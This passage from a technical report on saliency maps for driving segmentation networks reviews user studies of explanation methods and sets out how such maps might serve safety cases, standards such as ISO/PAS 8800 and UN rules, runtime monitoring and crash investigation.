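|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |

The network in the first task told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM improved people's predictions by 21 percentage points, while the heatmap that did not depend on the network gave no benefit, so the improvement came from information about the network and not from having a picture to look at. This is the strongest result in favour of saliency maps, and a driving engineer might look for the same kind of fault, where a label depends on the surroundings.

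In the leaf task, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave smaller but significant improvements over the three rounds. No method helped significantly with the foxes, which Colin and colleagues chose because the network often misclassified them.

They suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that the network used the snow is enough to predict its answers, but if both foxes have ears and the network responds to their shape, it isn't enough to know that it used the ears. They also found that maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. With only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

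The mislabelled pavement could be either kind of problem. A faithful map could show at a glance that the network relied on the hedge. But if the map highlighted the pavement itself, an engineer would still not know what about the surface had caused the error.

### Recognising a faulty network

An engineer often has to decide whether a whole network is fit for use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs, the predicted breeds and one of three gradient-based maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale.

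Testers firmly rejected networks with wrong training labels or a randomised last layer, but they did so because the predictions were visibly wrong and rarely because of the maps. They were less sure about a network that had learned to recognise breeds by their backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 with the plain gradient and with SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a sound network. With integrated gradients, both networks had a median of 3. Most testers noticed that the faulty network's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. The paper concludes that people fail to identify defective networks from maps, which seems a little harsh given the drop from 4 to 2. But everyone who gave these ratings saw maps, so the ratings don't show how much of the drop the maps caused.

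*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers showed some participants only the predictions. They also warned one group about possible spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested a ranking of the most influential training images and concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature the user names in advance.

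| Median recommendation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty network. SmoothGrad lowered the network's median rating from 4 to 3 out of 5, and the effect was significant among people who had received no warning. However, a rating of 3 does not stop the network from being released.

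Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from sound and faulty networks, using X-rays and dog photographs with planted signals such as a hospital tag. When an image contained the tag, the faulty network's maps usually marked it. But maps of ordinary images did not reveal the fault, and an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may never choose an image that contains it. All the methods performed poorly when the planted signal was a blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to mark.

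False alarms were also common. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared each gradient map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The average similarity was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the network used it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at revealing unsuspected spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

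### Usefulness is not faithfulness

These experiments measure what people can do with a map, but they can't show whether the map is faithful to the network. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a heatmap with no information about the classifier still helped people judge its labels. A faithful map may also be useless because it is too intricate to read, because the reader doesn't know the subject well enough, or because the location of the evidence doesn't answer the reader's question.

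Colin and colleagues compared the usefulness of six methods with their scores on a deletion test. The relation was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful. A developer therefore can't assume that a method with a good deletion score will help the people who use it. The result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the comparison covers few methods and tasks, and deletion tests measure faithfulness imperfectly.

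Measuring how much a map overlaps the object is also a poor substitute for testing the map with people. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between people's accuracy and three measures of how well a map locates the object. In HIVE, the correlations between such measures and people's confidence in a prediction were close to zero.

The maps could be more or less useful to engineers than to these participants. The participants looked at finished maps, often for only a few minutes, and could not change an image and run the network again. Engineers can, so a map that doesn't help them judge whether a prediction is right might still help them decide which part of the image to cover first. But the researchers also chose the images and asked participants about one prediction in each. An engineer has thousands of frames, each with perhaps half a million labelled pixels, and has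 to find a suspicious patch before a map of it can help.

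## What safety assurance would require of an explanation

Before a car drives itself on public roads, its developer has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe enough. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and splits it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that someone else can check. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites a complete published example for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians.

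The developer has to consider what harm each error could do. If the network labels pavement as vegetation, the consequences may be minor, because the car should stay off both. If it labels pavement as road, the car may drive where people walk. The part of a safety case that deals with pavement mislabelled as road might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What a saliency map could add |
|---|---|---|
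| The car stays off the pavement in the conditions it is approved for | Driving tests in simulation, on a track and on the road | Nothing |
| The network rarely labels pavement as road | Error rates on test images | Nothing |
| The test images cover the conditions of use | A comparison with records of real journeys | Ideas for missing scenes |
| The network recognises pavements without parked cars | Pairs of images with and without the cars | Ideas for objects to remove |
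| The car notices the remaining errors in time | A second sensor, uncertainty estimates, a monitor | Possibly a signal for the monitor |

In the third and fourth rows, the map is only a guide to what to test. A misleading map does not weaken the safety case, because the evidence comes from the test.

A developer could also cite the maps as evidence, for example that the network recognises pavements by their surface. The safety case would then also have to show that the maps are faithful for this network and layer, that the sample of maps covers the conditions of use, and that people interpret the maps correctly. All three would be hard to support at present. Masking tests give conflicting results about which methods are faithful, few comparisons use street scenes, and people in experiments often accepted wrong predictions that came with a map.

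### What the standards and regulations require

Two older standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different risks. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts one of the network's weights. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as an intact network that mislabels an unusual pavement. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), found that ISO 26262 was not explicitly designed for systems that learn from data. It also found that ISO 21448 requires a numerical acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard but doesn't define these criteria for AI.

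ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) filled part of the gap later that year. It extends both standards to AI, including AI that serves as a safety mechanism. It focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project because, according to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements. It also proposes a causal model of how AI systems fall short, which developers can use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Developers therefore have to consider why a network fails, which they can investigate with experiments as well as saliency maps.

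Saliency maps have only a minor place in ISO/PAS 8800. The final draft of August 2024 lists them in an informative annex of example measures, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. They take up less than a page there, compared with about four for redundancy. The specification also has a section on confidence in the tools that support AI safety work. If a developer cited saliency maps as evidence, the program that computed them would seem to be such a tool, and an assessor could reasonably ask how the developer had tested it.

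The American standard UL 4600 is also built around the safety case. It sets out what the case for an autonomous vehicle should address, but does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for performance.

The United Nations has taken a similar approach. In June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 on automated driving (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) and a corresponding UN Regulation, number 185 in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle rules (2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict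 tests with pass marks.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the technical regulation, listing virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and reporting after deployment. It does not mention explanations of a network's output, although a short summary may leave out detailed provisions. A guidance document should give more detail on acceptable evidence, and was due to go before the UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

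Authorities in the European Union approve new vehicle models through a type-approval system. In this system, UN regulations serve either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025). The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, affects type-approved vehicles mainly through the same system. Most of its duties for high-risk AI don't apply to these vehicles directly, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. These requirements include making a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, but they don't prescribe saliency maps or any other technique.

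### Finding faults in development

Developers can use saliency maps long before they write the final safety case. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe work by Nowak and others, who computed heatmaps for a network that detects bus charging points. The heatmaps helped them identify spurious predictions, and they then used the maps to augment the training data and make the network more robust.

A wrong saliency map usually wastes only the few minutes an engineer spends covering the wrong object in the image, unless the map looks so normal that the engineer stops investigating. Development teams can guard against this by using maps as a reason to start an investigation, but never as a reason to end one.

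The tests for this use can be fairly modest. The map should change when testers randomise weights that affect the label. The areas it highlights should also affect the label more often than random areas of the same size. The most relevant test would be to plant a known bias in driving images, because this shows whether the map can lead an engineer to a real fault. The test images should include many frames that the network mislabels, and the weather and lighting in which errors are common, because a method that works on correctly labelled scenes in good light may fail on the scenes that engineers most need to understand.

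A single map can take minutes to compute, which adds up over many frames. At the speeds that Mastroianni and Sager-Müller measured, 10,000 maps would take about 11 hours with Grad-CAM and 400 hours with LIME. An engineer could use Grad-CAM to choose 300 frames for closer study, then run feature ablation on those in about ten hours.

### Choosing between sensors or networks

A wrong saliency map could have lasting consequences if it led a manufacturer to choose the wrong camera, because the camera would go into every car of that model. Replacing a network is easier than replacing the cameras, but the developer would have to repeat much of the testing.

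For this use, the maps' values must be comparable, so the developer should keep the negative values, compare pairs of classes and report the contribution of the biases separately. If the networks have different designs, their internal layers may not correspond, so it's safer to mask the same parts of the scene for both networks and compare how their outputs change. Both sensors should record the same scenes, including some in low sun, deep shade, rain and darkness, where the differences between the sensors are likely to matter most.

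The developer also has to train each network several times. Suppose the pavement's own surface accounts for 60% of the margin between pavement and road with one camera and 75% with another. If retraining the same network can change this share by 20 percentage points, the 15-point difference is no reason to prefer either camera. The calculations can run overnight or for weeks, so speed is hardly a constraint.

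A developer could usually choose between two systems without saliency maps. The main concern is which system makes fewer dangerous errors, and a controlled comparison measures this directly. Maps could be more useful when the two systems have similar error rates. If the maps suggest that one network relies on parked cars, the developer can test both networks on streets without parked cars and choose based on the results.

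### Monitoring the network while driving

A monitor checks the network's output while the car is driving and can make the car slow down or stop if something seems wrong. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe one by Hacker and others for a network that recognises traffic signs. This monitor computes a saliency map by covering parts of the image, then measures the distance between this map and a stored map for the predicted type of sign. A large distance suggests that the network may have recognised the sign for unusual reasons.

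This approach would be hard to apply to segmentation. A stored map can represent stop signs because they look much alike, but pavements have no standard shape, and the network may have good reasons to use different surroundings in different streets.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error in one frame out of 10,000, and a monitor detects 90% of these errors but also raises an alarm in 1% of the frames without one. At ten frames per second, an hour of driving has 36,000 frames, in which the monitor would on average detect about three errors and raise about 360 false alarms.

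| In one hour of driving | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Sound frames | 35,996 | 360 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Many of the false alarms would probably cluster, because successive frames are similar, but the car would still brake far too often. Unnecessary braking is dangerous if another car is close behind, and a missed error could injure a pedestrian.

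A saliency-based monitor needs a different test from the other uses. Testers should measure how many dangerous errors it catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and check whether it catches any that a simpler signal, such as a low softmax probability, would miss. In principle, an unfaithful map could pass this test if it happened to look unusual whenever the network was wrong. But without knowing why the monitor worked, testers couldn't predict when it would stop working. They would have to test it in all the conditions in which the car may drive, and in conditions just outside them, because a monitor is most needed when the input is unfamiliar.

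Many methods are too slow to use while driving. A car at 50 km/h would cover about 56 metres in the four seconds that Grad-CAM took in the street comparison, and two kilometres in LIME's 144 seconds. Grad-CAM could run much faster in optimised software because it needs only one backward pass through part of the network. Masking methods are harder to speed up. If each run of the network took 20 milliseconds, one map would take almost four seconds with the 196-cell grid that Sakib and colleagues used for region masking. Running the cells in parallel would save time but use more of the car's computing power. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that a monitor must not take too long or use up the main system's resources.

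Shrinking the images also saves time but makes the segmentation less accurate. When Mastroianni and Sager-Müller reduced their street images from 2048×1024 to 512×256 pixels, a score for how well the network's segmentation matched the true outlines of people fell from 0.756 to 0.710.

A monitor based on saliency maps also isn't independent of the network it checks. If the network mistakes a pedestrian in a green coat for a hedge, the map for vegetation may look normal. A radar or lidar sensor, which measures the scene differently, is less likely to make the same mistake.

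### Investigating a crash

After a crash, an investigator may want to know why the network mislabelled a pedestrian. A misleading saliency map could lead the investigator to blame the wrong company. It could also lead the developer to correct the wrong fault and leave the real one in every car that uses the network.

Kuznietsov and colleagues think explanations could help establish liability, but they conclude that saliency maps and similar methods are not sufficient for regulations and courts because these methods are inconsistent and may be incorrect. A method that is faithful for 95% of frames may still fail on the frame that a court or regulator needs explained.

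An investigation could proceed in three steps:

1. Run the recorded frame through the same version of the network, with the same image processing, and check that it produces the same labels. This is possible only if the car saved the frame and the developer kept that version.
2. Correct the wrong label and replay the rest of the driving software. If the simulated car still hits the pedestrian, the label alone did not cause the crash.
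3. If the label did matter, look for the parts of the scene that caused it, by masking them one at a time and together, with several kinds of filling.

The investigator may not need a saliency map until the third step, and even then the masking experiment is stronger evidence. The map should agree with that experiment on this frame and on the frames just before it. Small changes to the image that don't affect the label should not move the highlighted areas. The investigator should also validate the saliency method beforehand on similar scenes, since a method that works in daylight may fail at night.

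Investigators usually have enough time that they don't need to rely on a quick approximation. At 20 milliseconds per run, they could test 100,000 altered versions of a frame in about 33 minutes. But even a good explanation of the label may not settle the legal question, because a court may also want to know whether the developer should have found the fault earlier. That depends on the developer's tests and records.

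### Does a safety case need explanations?

Kuznietsov and colleagues call explainable AI an "essential tool" for meeting the requirements of safe and trustworthy AI in driving. They argue that it helps engineers find errors, regulators audit systems and courts assign responsibility. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), consumers and regulators also expect the decisions of automated cars to be explainable, to confirm that the cars operate safely. Wörmann and colleagues add that people can't easily verify a network whose workings they don't understand.

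The limits of testing support this view. If a network misses a share $p$ of pedestrians, the chance that it misses none in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, a developer would need about three million encounters without a miss. Successive frames of the same pedestrian don't count as separate encounters. Even three million would not be enough if the tests left out an important condition. A network that relies on parked cars to recognise a pavement could pass every test on streets full of cars. Understanding how the network recognises a pavement could reveal the problem before it causes an accident.

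The opposing view is that performance tests, uncertainty estimates and redundancy can be enough for a safety argument without explanations. The UN rules for automated vehicles are compatible with this view. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads the University of Warwick's work on safe autonomy, describes the rules as technology neutral, with uniform performance requirements and testing, in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

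Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing required. If two independent systems each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters. A developer could show that each system is this good by testing it on about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and would not have to explain how either one works.

However, this calculation holds only if the systems fail independently. Suppose both work perfectly in clear weather, but each misses one pedestrian in ten in fog, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. Each system still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors in fog are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian in one foggy encounter in 100, or one encounter in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the rate given by the simple calculation. Testing in fog would reveal this, but only if the developer thought to do it. Saliency maps might help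 find less obvious shared weaknesses, such as two camera networks that both rely on parked cars to recognise a pavement.

Uncertainty estimates have a similar gap. An estimate is well calibrated if, for example, the network correctly labels 90% of the pixels to which it gives a probability of 90%. A developer can check this on test images, but the calibration may not hold on streets that differ from those images. A network that has learned to associate hedges with vegetation may be very confident when it mislabels the pavement beside a hedge.

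The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. The review by Kuznietsov and colleagues covers heatmaps, but also networks designed to be interpretable and simple models that check complex ones. It describes heatmaps as fragile and unreliable, and it found no user studies of the group of methods that includes them. So explanations of some kind could be essential even if saliency maps are not. The argument for calling explanations essential also shows only that they are useful for several purposes, not that other methods couldn't serve those purposes.

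Hofmarcher and colleagues propose using segmentation to explain what a car does. Their segmentation network labels the scene, and a separate driving system uses the labels to make decisions. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, an engineer can see from the labels that the network mistook a shadow for a pedestrian. The labels explain the braking without a saliency map, but they don't explain why the network made the mistake.

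Developers need to understand such mistakes to tell whether a correction will also work on other streets. A removal test with a control edit gives them evidence of the cause, however they came to suspect it, so they don't need to trust a saliency map for this. Kuznietsov and colleagues regard uncertainty estimates, rigorous testing and thorough documentation as necessary alongside explanations.

It makes sense to turn every fault that a map helps to find into a permanent test, because the old maps don't describe a retrained network. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for periodic review of the assurance argument and for renewed validation after retraining. A removal test can run automatically on every new version, with a limit set in advance. For example, the limit could be that no more than 1% of pavements change their label when the parked cars are removed.
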